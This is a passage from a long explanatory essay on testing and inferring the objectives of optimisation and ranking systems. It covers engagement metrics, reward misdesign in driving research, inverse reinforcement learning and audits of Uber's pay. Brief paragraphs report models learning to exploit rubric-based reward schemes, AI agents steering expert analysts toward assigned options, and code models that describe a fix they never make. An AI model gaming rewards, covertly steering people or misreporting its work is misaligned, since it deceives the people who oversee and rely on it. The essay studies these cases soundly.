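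The best evidence for engagement ranking concerns retention, the share of users who keep coming back. Cunningham and colleagues (2024) brought together experts from platforms and universities for *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* and found strong evidence that engagement ranking increases retention. In a 2020 experiment run with Meta, Guess and colleagues (2023) found that people moved to a chronological feed spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram. The *Nature* experiment found an effect in the same direction on X. A chronological feed has no weights to dispute, but it puts a close friend's news below whatever a prolific account posted in the last hour, and many people evidently use it less.

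The company wants return visits, but these only partly measure what the user wants. People go back to services they value and to services they wish they could stop using, and retention figures can't distinguish between the two.

The evidence also does not support relying on engagement alone. Cunningham and colleagues found that platforms can raise retention further by adding indicators of quality or by asking users about individual posts. Activity on Facebook did not fall when the company stopped rewarding anger. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues cite an early study that found no measurable loss of engagement when researchers moved posts with anti-democratic attitudes down the feed. An operator that claims it must choose between healthier content and keeping its users should therefore be able to produce test results that support the claim.

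### The metric that decides which weights stay

Companies usually choose weights by experiment and keep whichever set does better on a chosen metric, as the delivery firm did when it judged its lateness weights by the wage bill. Twitter's 2023 documentation said that its engineers had adjusted the weights to improve "platform metrics". The metric is also an objective, because it determines which weights the company keeps.

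Suppose a company tests two reply weights and gets these invented results:

| Measure | Reply weight 5 | Reply weight 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per user per day | **31.0** | 30.2 |
| Users who say the feed was worth their time | 52% | **56%** |
| Users still active six months later | 81% | **82%** |

The company keeps the weight of 5 if it judges the test by minutes, but switches to 2 if it uses the survey. The six-month figure also favours 2, but a company that ends its tests after two weeks won't have that figure. A compromise rule may do little to resolve the disagreement. If the company adopts the survey's choice only when minutes fall by no more than 1%, it keeps the weight of 5, because minutes fell by 2.6%.

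After many such tests, the weights will reflect the metric more than the intentions of the people who first set them. An engineer might start with a low reply weight to discourage arguments. If colleagues test a slightly higher value every few months and keep each change that increases time spent on the app, the weight will rise without anyone deciding that arguments are good. A reader of X's code can see that the weight on a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708, but not which result led X to keep the change. A reviewer needs to know the metric, the length of the test and the losses the company was willing to accept.

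Facebook used its points for meaningful social interactions both to rank posts and to measure the company's success. Hagey and Horwitz report that in 2020 Facebook staff proposed to stop boosting posts for the comments and reshares they were likely to generate further down the chain. The company had already done this for political and health content. According to an internal memo, Mark Zuckerberg was unwilling to extend the change if it significantly reduced meaningful social interactions. Facebook was therefore judging a proposal to give less credit for comments and reshares by a metric that counted them. A reviewer can check for this problem in other systems by seeing whether the success metric includes any of the terms under review.

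## Testing a specification before and after launch

A reviewer can't find a fault in an objective's terms by using a success metric that contains those terms, so they need a standard from outside the formula. One such standard is people's judgement of whole outcomes. A dispatcher who can't say how much a late minute should count may still be able to say which of two finished plans is better.

### Ranking pairs of outcomes

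The reviewer writes down pairs of results, asks people to choose the better one in each pair before they see any scores, and then scores both with the objective. A reversal is a pair that the objective ranks in the opposite order from people's choices. Pairs that differ in only one respect are the easiest to interpret. The delivery firm's score ignores fatigue, so if two plans differ only in their longest shift, anyone who prefers the plan with the shorter shift has found a term missing from the score.

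Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, applied this test to research in which software learns to drive by maximising a score called a reward. They compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Of the nine reward functions for which they could estimate both scores, seven gave the crash the higher one. The function used with the CARLA driving simulator awarded a point per metre of progress and deducted 0.00002 for a completely wrecked car. A crash halfway along a one-kilometre route therefore scored about 501, and staying parked scored zero. (All nine came from research projects, and one was for a racing video game.)

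This comparison is one of eight checks that Knox and colleagues propose. A formula that fails any of the first four in the table below has a fault. Failing any of the last four is a reason to investigate.

| Check for | How the delivery firm could fail |
|---|---|
| Rewarding a method instead of a result | The score favours compact rounds, even when a longer round would be punctual |
| Ordering outcomes differently from people | Plan A outscores Plan B, though everyone consulted prefers B |
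| Tolerating too much risk | A saving of ten euros outweighs a one-in-five chance that a round runs past midnight |
| Loopholes | The software moves late parcels to the next day's list, where they count as punctual |
| Missing terms | Nothing in the score depends on fatigue |
| Counting one thing twice | The score charges for late minutes and again for the refunds they cause |
| Tuning by trial and error | A manager changes w until last week's plans look right |
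| An incomplete description | The records give w but not the definition of lateness |

Ranking a few dozen pairs might take an afternoon, but only if the reviewer has the whole specification. Of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied most closely, only one described its specification thoroughly, and they had to write to researchers about the other nine. The test also misses any outcome that nobody thought to put in a pair. And a formula can pass by ranking two outcomes correctly even if the gap between their scores is badly wrong.

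### The crash rate a score allows

Two of the nine functions scored the parked car above the crash. For these two, Knox and colleagues calculated the crash rate above which staying parked scored better than driving.

One function was for crossing a road junction. The car lost 0.01 points every fifth of a second, lost 10 for a collision and gained 1 for reaching the other side. Knox and colleagues assumed that a successful crossing covered 20 metres in four seconds and that a parked car ran out of time after 20 seconds. The scores are then:

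- successful crossing: 1 − 20 × 0.01 = 0.8
- crash halfway: −10 − 10 × 0.01 = −10.1
- staying parked: −100 × 0.01 = −1

If p is the share of trips that succeed, driving and staying parked tie when

0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1

which gives p = 9.1/10.9, or about 0.835. Driving therefore scores better than staying parked unless more than about one trip in six ends in a crash. At that rate the car makes roughly five successful crossings and one half-crossing per crash, so it crashes every 110 metres.

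Suppose people would tolerate one crash per 2,000 kilometres, or one per 100,000 crossings. Each successful crossing scores 1.8 points more than staying parked, so by the same arithmetic the collision penalty would have to be about 180,000 points instead of 10.

Even the most cautious of the nine functions would have scored driving above parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues estimated a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American would.

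One argument for small crash penalties is that a car still learning to drive crashes a lot, so a huge penalty may teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues answer that researchers can start with a more competent car, or raise the penalty during training until it reaches its proper value. A delivery firm's solver doesn't learn by having accidents, so its operator can't use this argument to justify a small penalty.

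The calculation takes minutes once the reviewer has the formula, but it depends on assumptions about typical trips, which the reviewer should vary. A flawed formula can also pass. The junction formula deducts the same 10 points for scraping a bumper as for killing a pedestrian, and a larger flat penalty could produce an acceptable crash rate without correcting that.

### Measuring agreement with a person's ranking

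Experts often fail to notice faults in formulas they have written. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues asked 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning to write a reward function for a small grid game. A creature has to find water and food, can't eat while thirsty, and should spend as little time hungry as possible. In 53% of cases, the function failed to encode this task.

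Most of the faults depended on the layout. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the functions led to the right behaviour, but only 47% did when they were in opposite corners. A designer who tested only the easy layout would have missed these faults, as would a delivery firm that tested its weights only on a quiet day. One participant's function gave 0.3 points for every moment the creature was hungry but not thirsty, so in theory the best strategy was to stand at the water and drink forever. Like 83% of the participants, this person had set the points by how good each situation seemed. Only 30% talked about how the points would add up over time.

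Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a number to help with this, the trajectory alignment coefficient. A trajectory is a complete course of events, such as one drive or one day's deliveries. A person ranks several trajectories, the formula scores them, and the coefficient compares the two orders pair by pair:

coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

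P is the number of pairs that the score and the person put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only by the score, and Y is the number tied only by the person. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for a complete reversal.

Suppose one of the delivery firm's drivers ranks the plans by their longest shift (C, B, A). With w at 1, the score's order is B, C, A. Two pairs agree and one doesn't, so the coefficient is 1/3. With w at 0.5, it is −1. For a manager who ranks the plans by wages (A, B, C), the coefficient is −1/3 with w at 1 and 1 with w at 0.5. A coefficient is therefore of little use unless the report names the person who ranked the plans.

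Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 practitioners, who repeatedly chose between two reward functions for a version of the same grid game. They picked the function that trained the better player 65% of the time without the coefficient, 93% with it, and 95% when they also saw a chart of the disagreements. They took about half as long with the coefficient alone, but the difference was not statistically significant and left out the time needed to produce the ranking. The ranking came from the game's own success measure instead of a person, so it was free of the mistakes and changes of mind that a dispatcher would bring.

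In a more demanding follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) had another 11 practitioners set eight weights for a simulated moon landing, using an expert's choices between 15 pairs of video clips. Everyone could see how their weights scored each clip, but only six people could see the coefficient. Landers trained with those six people's weights touched down on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five people's. With so few people, the size of the gain is very uncertain. The work was still laborious, averaging 44 adjustments with the coefficient and 50 without.

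It isn't clear how many comparisons a reviewer needs. In the grid game, 12 ranked trajectories gave nearly the same answers as 1,200. But *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) found that, in a racing game, the coefficient predicted success reliably only above a certain number of preferences, and that ten per round for at most four rounds was probably too few. This may be partly because a full ranking of 12 trajectories contains 66 pairwise comparisons, and the grid game is much simpler.

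A formula can get a high coefficient despite a serious reversal. One that orders 65 of 66 pairs correctly gets 0.97, even if it ranks a crash above a parked car in the remaining pair. The reviewer should ask for the list of reversed pairs as well as the coefficient.

### Solving again under other definitions

People may agree about the weights and still disagree about what the formula should count. The reviewer can solve the same problem under each definition that somebody would defend. Here are three ways to charge for lateness in the delivery firm's plans, using the waits from the earlier grace-period example. The prices keep Plan A's charge at 300 euros in all three, because otherwise changing the definition would also change how much lateness matters.

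| What the score counts | Charge for A | Charge for B | Charge for C | Plan selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every late minute, at 1 euro | 300 | 120 | 90 | B |
| Every late customer, at 15 euros | 300 | 90 | 60 | B |
| The longest wait, at 20 euros a minute | 300 | 400 | 450 | A |

The report should cover who is affected as well as what changes. Under the third definition, 20 customers wait instead of six, but none waits more than 15 minutes. One driver works eleven hours instead of ten. Over a month of real orders, the reviewer would count the days when the plan changed and list the drivers and districts that gained or lost.

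*Workload Equity in Vehicle Routing* (Matl, Hartl and Vidal, 2018) compared 18 definitions of a fair division of work between drivers. Each definition combined one of three things a firm might balance (distance, load or number of stops) with one of six formulas for measuring imbalance, and the study solved 110 routing problems under all 18. In one sample problem about balancing loads, 66 different plans were good compromises between cost and fairness under at least one of the six formulas. Apart from the cheapest plan, only seven of these were good compromises under every formula.

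The choice of what to balance mattered much more than the choice of formula. Matl and colleagues took the plans that were best under one definition of balance and measured how much of the attainable range of cost and balance they covered under another. On the larger problems, plans that evened out the number of stops by standard deviation covered 98% of that range when judged by the Gini coefficient of stops, but only 29% when judged by the standard deviation of distance. Asking drivers whether stops or kilometres tire them more is therefore probably a better use of a firm's time than debating formulas. Cost is a weak reason to avoid the question, because on the larger problems, plans that cost 5% to 10% more than the cheapest came close to the best possible balance.

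When several features are in dispute, *One Model Many Scores* (2023) recommends a multiverse analysis, in which a reviewer lists every relevant design decision, runs all the combinations and checks which decisions change a fairness score. Four features with three definitions each need 81 runs, and ten need 59,049. The reviewer can save time by changing one definition at a time, but will miss effects that appear only when two definitions change together.

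Solving the problem again with different definitions can't test a definition that nobody proposed, or reveal an error in records that all the definitions share. A small total change can also wrongly suggest that the choice of definition doesn't matter. If a new definition changes only 2% of deliveries, but all of them are in one district of tall buildings without lifts, the change is still large for the people who live there.

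### Looking for a winner that everyone rejects

A test set of ordinary days may not show where a formula fails. The reviewer should also try bad days, such as one with heavy snow or half the vans out of service, and look at the plan that scores best.

Suppose one of the delivery firm's vans breaks down, and the penalty for skipping a parcel is 10,000 euros. The software can either hold one bulky parcel until tomorrow or deliver it today by making 100 other customers wait three hours each. At w = 0.5, those 18,000 late minutes cost 9,000 euros, so the software makes the customers wait. Both the penalty and w looked reasonable in the inventory, and on a normal day the software would never have had to trade one off against the other.

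Reviewers can also use the solver to find the plan with the longest shift among those that score within 1% of the best. If that plan contains a 15-hour shift, the score does almost nothing to protect drivers from long shifts. Reviewers should test assumptions too. After the school-bus failure in Jefferson County, no reviewer should approve a timetable without testing it with slower stops.

Drivers should also see the winning plans. *Workload Equity in Vehicle Routing Problems* observes that some supposedly fair route plans lack credibility because a person can see at a glance how to improve them. For self-driving cars, however, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) considers it impractical to check by hand whether a reward encourages bad behaviour, and suggests that software that generates dangerous traffic situations could be a first step towards automatic checks.

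Extreme inputs can also show whether a program matches its written description. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (Li and Hai, 2026) tests programs against rules that any correct program must satisfy. For instance, an extra van can't make the best score worse, because the firm could leave it parked. These tests rely on the solver, whereas *OptArgus* has language models judge the program. A full check takes about 25 very short solver runs. The tests raised no false alarms on correct programs, while an earlier method with a fixed threshold flagged 54.9% of them.

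The tests caught 56.1% of the core errors that Li and Hai planted, so a program that passes may well be wrong. Li and Hai also proved that such tests can't detect certain errors, such as an error in a limit that never affects the answer during the test. Nor can they detect a consistent mistake in the units of a single number, unless the program has an interchangeable item to compare it with. The delivery firm's mix-up between minutes and hours would pass, because more lateness still raises the cost.

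### Faults in the request itself

A program can match its description and still have the wrong target. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) tested whether language models detect one such fault, which also caused the misleading asthma result in the pneumonia project. In child welfare, for example, staff need to know how likely a child is to come to harm if nobody intervenes, but the records include children whom the authorities helped. Under certain assumptions, training only on cases where nobody intervened corrects the fault.

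Zhang and Coston asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write prediction programs without mentioning the problem.

| Setting | Correct target, six earlier models | Correct target, five newer models | Newer models that mentioned the problem but didn't fix it in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child welfare | 0% | 23% | 57% |
| Health care | 0% | 2% | 40% |
| Employment | 20% | 78% | 14% |

The last column describes a false pass, in which a reviewer reads a sensible paragraph about past decisions affecting the outcomes and may assume that the code deals with them. Writing a clear request takes little effort by comparison. The newer models almost always chose the right target once the request explained the intervention and how staff would use the predictions. When the request specified the target, the assumption and the method, 99% to 100% of programs were correct.

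Human approval may be a weaker check than it appears. Zhang and Coston cite a randomised study by Herdağdelen and colleagues in which expert analysts worked with AI agents instructed to favour randomly assigned options. The experts followed the agent in 86% of choices about matters such as outcome measures and weighting. A reviewer can guard against this by writing down a preferred target before reading the model's proposal.

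### Watching what the score leaves out

Tests before launch can't show how people will respond to a system, or what it will do over months. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof that an optimiser can push an omitted good to its floor gives a reason to monitor those goods in particular. Before launch, the delivery firm could write down what it will watch and what it will do:

| Quantity outside the score | Level before launch | Trigger | Action |
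|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts longer than ten hours | 4% | Above 6% for two weeks | Cap shifts at ten hours |
| Average lateness in the worst-served district | 9 minutes | Above 12 minutes for two weeks | Restore the old weights there |
| Drivers who leave each month | 2% | Above 3% for two months | Interview drivers and review the specification |

Fixing the triggers in advance matters because a manager who has just announced a saving will be tempted to explain away a rise in long shifts. Someone also needs the authority to carry out the action without that manager's consent.

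The firm should keep a comparison group on the old specification. Suppose it lowers w at ten depots chosen at random from 20. Over the autumn, the average longest shift rises from 9.2 to 10.1 hours at those depots and from 9.3 to 9.9 hours at the others. The lower weight probably accounts for about 0.3 of the 0.9-hour rise, and Christmas parcels for much of the rest, but with only ten depots in each group, a gap that small could be chance. The comparison also leaves half the depots without any improvement the change brings, and it is unreliable if depots lend each other drivers.

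Regular records help to show when a problem began. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied models that learned to exploit the marking schemes used to train them. Comparing the start of training with the end could reveal the exploitation, but could confuse when it became obvious with when it began. In three successful cases, an AI agent found one version of the model from before the change and one from after, then narrowed the interval between them. Most of these shortcuts left visible traces, such as repeated words or templates, so subtler ones may be harder to date. An operator that saves its settings and results every week can search in the same way, then check what else changed in the week the problem began.

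Monitoring can give a false pass when harm builds up slowly. If long shifts become 1.5% more common each month and the firm compares each month with the one before, an alert set at a 5% rise will never go off, although long shifts will be almost 20% more common after a year. The firm should always compare against the level before launch. Averages can also mislead, because the share of long shifts may stay at 4% while the same three drivers end up working all of them.

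## Inferring an undisclosed objective from outside

Most of these tests require the specification, and many operators keep theirs secret. Workers, users, researchers and regulators then have to infer the objective from the decisions they can see. This usually rules out some objectives, but it rarely leaves only one.

### Working backwards from one decision

Inverse optimisation starts with a decision and looks for the objectives or constraints that would make it the best one available. Chan, Mahmood and Zhu (2021), in *Inverse Optimization*, review its uses in transport, health care and power systems. Write θ for the unknown numbers in the objective and f(x, θ) for the score of a decision x, where lower is better. If the operator chose x̂, the values of θ that fit are those for which

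f(x̂, θ) ≤ f(x, θ) for every permitted decision x

Suppose a customers' group sees the delivery firm run Plan B. The group knows that Plans A and C were also available, that the score adds up wages and lateness, and that a paid hour costs 25 euros. It doesn't know w, the price of a late minute. B ties with A at one value of w and with C at another, so the group can work out only that w is between about 0.56 and 2.50 euros. If it doesn't know the hourly wage either, it learns only that the firm treats a paid hour as worth between 10 and 45 late minutes.

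### Which observations narrow the range

If the firm faces the same three plans every day and runs Plan B for a year, the group will know no more about w than it did after one day. Ahmadi, Ganjkhanloo and Ghobadi (2026), in *Pooled Inverse Optimization*, prove a general version of this for linear problems, in which the score and the limits are weighted sums. The best decision is almost always a single corner of the permitted region, and a cone of objectives would select it. With 100 times as many noisy records of the same decision, the bound on the error in their estimate of that decision shrinks to a tenth, but the cone of objectives that fit the true decision doesn't narrow.

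New choices are more useful. Suppose that on Tuesday the firm pays 75 euros more in wages to avoid 60 late minutes, so w is at least 1.25 euros per late minute. On Wednesday it declines to pay 50 euros to avoid 25 late minutes, so w is at most 2.00. If on another day the firm declines to pay 5 euros per late minute, the group learns nothing, because it already knew w was below 5.

Sometimes no single value of w fits every choice. If on Thursday the firm refuses to pay 50 euros to avoid 50 late minutes, w can't be more than 1.00, which contradicts the result from Tuesday. Researchers then look for the value that comes closest to fitting. One method minimises the total amount by which the chosen plans fall short of the best scores. Here it gives a w of 1.25, with a shortfall of 12.50 euros. That estimate may be reasonable if a dispatcher made a mistake, but it would be misleading if the manager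 changed w on Wednesday night.

### A term or limit the observer can't see

Now suppose that w is really 0.5, and that the firm's score also includes 20 euros for each hour of the longest shift. Plans A, B and C then score 1,370, 1,360 and 1,380, so the firm runs Plan B. The customers' group, which knows only about wages and lateness, will conclude that a late minute costs at least 0.56 euros.

More evidence can make the group more confident in a wrong estimate. On a day when two plans have equally long shifts, the firm refuses to pay 50 euros to avoid 80 late minutes. The group now puts w between 0.56 and 0.63, a much narrower range that still excludes the true value. The group can detect the mistake only if the firm also refuses to pay 50 euros to avoid 95 late minutes, because then no value of w fits. An investigator who suspects a missing term should therefore look for days when the plans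 differ in lateness but not in that term.

A hidden constraint causes a similar problem. If the firm forbids shifts of more than ten hours, Plan A was never available, so the choice of B does not narrow the lower end of the range for w, and w could be zero. An outsider may know neither the objective nor the constraints, but Chan and colleagues point out that methods for linear problems generally estimate one and take the other as known.

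### Many rewards for the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning applies the same idea to systems that make a series of decisions. It tries to recover the reward function, the rule that scores each step, from the behaviour of a system that maximises the total score. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) identified the central difficulty as degeneracy, meaning that many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives an extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere, which makes all behaviour equally good.

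Sensible reward functions can also be impossible to tell apart. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out exactly which changes to a reward leave the best behaviour the same. One of them, potential shaping, has been known since the 1990s:

new reward = old reward + γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

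Here γ is the discount rate, which makes later rewards count for less, and Φ is any function that gives each situation a number (zero once the task is over). Suppose a courier system earns 10 points for delivering a parcel and nothing for collecting it. Once the courier has the parcel, they can only wait or deliver it. With γ at 0.9 and Φ at 4 while the courier has the parcel, the new reward is 3.6 points for collection, −0.4 for each step spent waiting and 6 for delivery. If the courier delivers the parcel straight after collecting it, the total value at the start is 0.9 × 10 = 9 under the old reward and 3.6 + 0.9 × 6 = 9 under the new one. The best behaviour is also the same under both, so watching the courier, for however long, would not show whether the operator values collections in themselves.

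Skalse and colleagues explain that this ambiguity does not matter if all the candidate rewards lead to the same decisions in the intended use. An outsider who only wants to predict tomorrow's dispatching may therefore not need the true reward. But a reward that fits perfectly in one environment can be useless in another. They prove that, for many kinds of data, such a reward can imply almost anything about actions whose consequences have changed. A regulator faces this problem when trying to predict how a platform would respond to a new limit on working hours.

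Observing a system in different conditions helps, as it did with the delivery firm. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show that, for a class of decision-makers whose choices are partly random, sufficiently different environments can help identify the reward. The observer must also assume something about how the decision-maker chooses, and that assumption may be wrong. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that nobody can realistically eliminate both ambiguity about the reward and errors in this assumption, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

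### Collecting evidence in practice

These methods require knowing which options the operator turned down, and outsiders rarely have this information. In practice, investigators therefore tend to measure a system's effects on people and then ask which objectives could explain them.

| Method | What it provides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Personal-data requests | The operator's own records about one person | The operator chose the fields and definitions |
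| Pooled worker data | Patterns across many workers | Volunteers may be unlike other workers |
| Test accounts | Responses to behaviour that the researcher controls | The researcher can't replay the same moment with one detail changed |
| Natural experiments | Responses to an outside event, such as a storm | The researcher can't choose what changes |

Test accounts suit social media better than gig work, where an account may need a licensed driver and a car. *AutoLike* (Le, Elmalaki and colleagues, 2025) describes software that learns which interactions, such as likes, push TikTok's feed towards a chosen topic or mood. Such software could show what appears in the feed of a teenager who keeps liking sad videos. It wouldn't reveal the weight of a like, because a weight of 0.5 on a 6% predicted probability of a like adds as much to a video's score as a weight of 1 on a 3% probability. Unless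 a platform publishes its weights, as X has, an outsider sees only the combined effect of weights and predictions.

Researchers also have to separate the effect of who a user appears to be from the effect of what the user does. If a 25-year-old and a 55-year-old get different feeds, the platform may be responding to their ages or to the posts they linger on. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) addresses this by having AI agents run the accounts, since the agents can follow the same rules of behaviour while the age on the profile varies.

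A natural experiment relies on a change that the researcher didn't arrange. Rain, for instance, increases demand for taxis without anyone editing the pricing formula. Brodeur and Nield used bad weather in New York this way in 2018. Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, cite their results as evidence that dynamic pricing can reduce drivers' income.

### What 258 Uber drivers' records showed

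Binns and colleagues ran their own investigation of Uber using personal-data requests. Uber used to take a fixed share of each British fare, at first 20% and later 25%. In February 2023 it announced dynamic pricing in London, and by that summer it had extended it to the rest of the UK. The passenger's fare and the driver's pay now vary separately, and Uber stopped showing drivers the fare. One driver learned from a passenger that she had paid £64 for a trip that earned the driver £32. Uber has since banned drivers from asking passengers what they paid.

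People in the UK have a legal right to a copy of the data a company holds about them. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that campaigns for gig workers, requested this data from Uber on drivers' behalf. Researchers analysed the records of 258 drivers, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. Uber typically sent 40 to 45 files per driver, with no trip number to connect fares to payments, so the researchers matched them by time.

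They also asked 15 drivers what to measure. The drivers wanted to see hourly pay with waiting time included, and called it "the real line" on the graph. Uber counts only the time spent driving to a pick-up or carrying a passenger, although the UK Supreme Court held in 2021 that time spent logged in to the app and waiting for a trip is also working time.

| Measure | Before dynamic pricing | After dynamic pricing |
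|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay, including waiting | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Hourly pay, excluding waiting | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's share of the fare, mean | 25% | 25% |
| Uber's share of the fare, median | 25% | 29% |
| Uber's surplus per hour, excluding waiting | £8.47 | £11.70 |

Drivers' pay fell by 14% between the years before and after the change if waiting counts as work, and by 3% if it doesn't. These figures are adjusted for inflation but not for drivers' costs such as fuel and insurance. In most months since 2023, drivers spent longer waiting for their next job than carrying passengers.

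Uber could make more money without changing its average percentage cut, because it took a larger share of the fare on expensive trips. Suppose it keeps 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare. The average of the two percentages is 25%, but Uber has kept £17 out of £50, or 34%. On some real trips Uber kept more than half the fare, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. The University of Oxford (2025) announced that Uber's commission had risen from around 25% to 29%, which is true of the median but not the mean.

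The share also depends on how one treats discounts. If a £20 trip has a £4 discount and the driver gets £14, the researchers count £6 as Uber's share, although Uber keeps only £2. They argue that the full price is Uber's real valuation of the trip. That is defensible, but the resulting share doesn't measure how much money Uber kept.

The 38% rise in surplus needs more caution than the pay figures. Uber's fare records are unusable for the year before dynamic pricing, so the baseline for the rise covers January 2020 to February 2022. Uber's commission was still 20% in 2020, so some of the increase came from the move to 25%. Binns and colleagues also don't mention adjusting the surplus for inflation.

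Drivers fared differently. Of the 114 with records for every month from a year before the change to a year after, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. Their average fell from £18.52 to £17.07. (The paper calls this a larger drop than the one across all drivers, but £1.45 is less than £3.14, so the two comparisons may treat inflation differently.)

To test how predictable pay was, the researchers trained models on more than 60 details of each trip, such as distance and time of day. They scored the models with R², where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. A model trained on 2021 data scored 0.84 for 2022, but one trained on 2022 data scored −54 for 2023. A model trained on 2023 data scored 0.89 for 2024, so pay still followed a pattern, but not the one drivers had learned. The pandemic had also disrupted predictions, and the score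 for 2020 was −0.05.

### Uber's reply and the limits of the records

Uber said that it did not recognise the figures (TaxiPoint, *Uber rejects University of Oxford study*, 2025). It said British drivers had earned over £1 billion between January and March 2025, up from the same period a year earlier, and received weekly summaries showing Uber's share. But total earnings can rise while individual pay falls. If there are 10% more drivers and each earns 5% less, the total rises by 4.5%. A weekly average can also hide Uber taking a large share of a single fare.

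The study has limits that Uber's reply doesn't mention. Uber has about 100,000 drivers in the UK, and those who sign up with a campaign group may have had more trouble than most. Binns and colleagues also say they can't isolate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay or waiting, because passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers were changing too. During the gradual roll-out, cities still on the old system might have served as a comparison, but Uber never published the dates for each region.

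It is even harder to infer from the records what Uber's software maximises. A company that wanted the highest possible margin would take more from expensive trips, but so might one that wanted to find every passenger a car quickly and used those trips to subsidise journeys that drivers would otherwise refuse. The second explanation is close to Uber's own, which is that dynamic pricing lets it pay more for less attractive trips, according to the Irish Examiner's *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm*. The trips on which Uber lost money fit that account, but a company maximising long-run profit might also accept some losses to keep customers.

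The records also do not show whether Uber sets pay according to a driver's past behaviour. A collective claim filed in Amsterdam in 2026, which concerns about 241,000 drivers, alleges that it does. Uber denies this and says its pay offers do not depend on whether a driver has accepted or rejected trips in the past. According to Binns and colleagues, its chief executive had told investors that the company's focus was "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver". That statement describes an ambition and could refer to matching drivers with trips they like. Better evidence would be the pay offered for the same trip, at the same time, to drivers with different histories.

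### Tools that workers run themselves

Drivers can pool their own pay records without waiting for a company to answer a data request. *FairFare* (2025) describes a web application, designed with labour organisers, that lets ride-hailing drivers in the United States do this. The application uses Argyle, a service that retrieves workers' earnings data, to collect what the passenger paid and what the driver received, and then estimates the platform's share. Organisers had previously asked drivers for screenshots, but wanted totals across many drivers to test individual complaints and show lawmakers figures that would stand up to challenge. Binns and colleagues report that the project influenced a Colorado law requiring platforms to show drivers the fare before they accept a trip.

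This is easier for drivers than making sense of 40 files, but the data pass through another company, which may not have everything in the platform's records. This method also relies on volunteers, as the British study did. Regulators can avoid relying on volunteers by requiring companies to report every trip, and New York and Chicago already publish trip data from ride-hailing companies.

Pooling pay data can reveal effects that no single worker would notice. The Shipt Calculator let workers for the American delivery service Shipt compare their pay. It showed that a new pay algorithm had affected workers inconsistently, so a worker whose pay had gone up could honestly have told colleagues that the change was an improvement.

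### The fabricated "desperation score"

A leak seems to offer the specification itself, which all these methods lack. In early January 2026, an anonymous Reddit user claiming to be an engineer at an unnamed food-delivery app wrote that the company gave its drivers a "desperation score". According to the post, drivers who instantly accepted badly paid orders got a high score, and the software then stopped showing them better-paid ones. The post received 86,000 upvotes, and a screenshot of it on X drew more than 36 million views.

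In Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit*, Casey Newton describes how he checked the story. The poster sent him a photo of an Uber Eats employee badge and an 18-page technical document full of charts and formulas. Google's Gemini detected a watermark showing that Google's AI had generated or edited most or all of the badge. A former engineer at a ride-hailing company found mistakes in the document. When Newton asked for the poster's name and a LinkedIn profile, the poster ended the conversation. Engadget's *Viral Reddit post critical of food delivery apps may have been AI-generated* reports that DoorDash and Uber Eats denied the allegations and that The Verge also received a badge that appeared to be AI-generated. By then, some news outlets had already lent the claims credibility, Jones (2026) reports in *AI-generated Reddit post shows challenges in detecting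 fact from fiction*.

The document fooled Newton at first. He writes that its length would once have suggested it was real, because few people would have done so much work for a hoax, but software can now produce such a report in minutes. A better warning sign was that it supported every allegation in the post, including ones about evading regulators that didn't belong in a paper on system design. The engineer told Newton that real companies run experiments and write narrow reports on the results.

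Because the post was a hoax, it doesn't show whether any platform has a desperation score, but pooled records could test the idea. If such a score existed, drivers who accept almost everything should get worse offers than choosier drivers in the same area at the same hour. The British Uber records weakly suggest the opposite, since drivers whose hourly pay held up or rose tended to have slightly higher acceptance rates. But that comparison didn't match drivers by place and time, and it concerns taxi trips rather than food deliveries.

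## Who should choose the weights

An outsider who works out a platform's weights, or reads them in a published file, still can't change them. The delivery firm's operations manager chose the weight of 0.5 euros per late minute last January. If the drivers and customers learn this and want a different one, somebody has to decide whose view counts.

*The Axiom of Consent* (2026) lists several aims a designer could adopt, including the greatest total benefit, equality and protection for whoever does worst. These aims answer different questions, so more calculation won't settle which to choose. The paper adds that giving a badly affected minority a larger weight makes their exposure visible but can't by itself settle their rights or what compensation they should get. The firm therefore has to decide which concerns to treat as limits before it asks anyone to weigh the rest.

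### The operator and its experts

There is a good case for letting the operator choose the weights. It is liable for what the system does, pays the wages and refunds, and knows what happened the last time it changed a weight. It can also act quickly, and outsiders can hold one manager responsible more easily than a crowd. Leaving the choice to the operator suits decisions whose costs it bears, such as how much fuel to burn to reduce wear on its vans.

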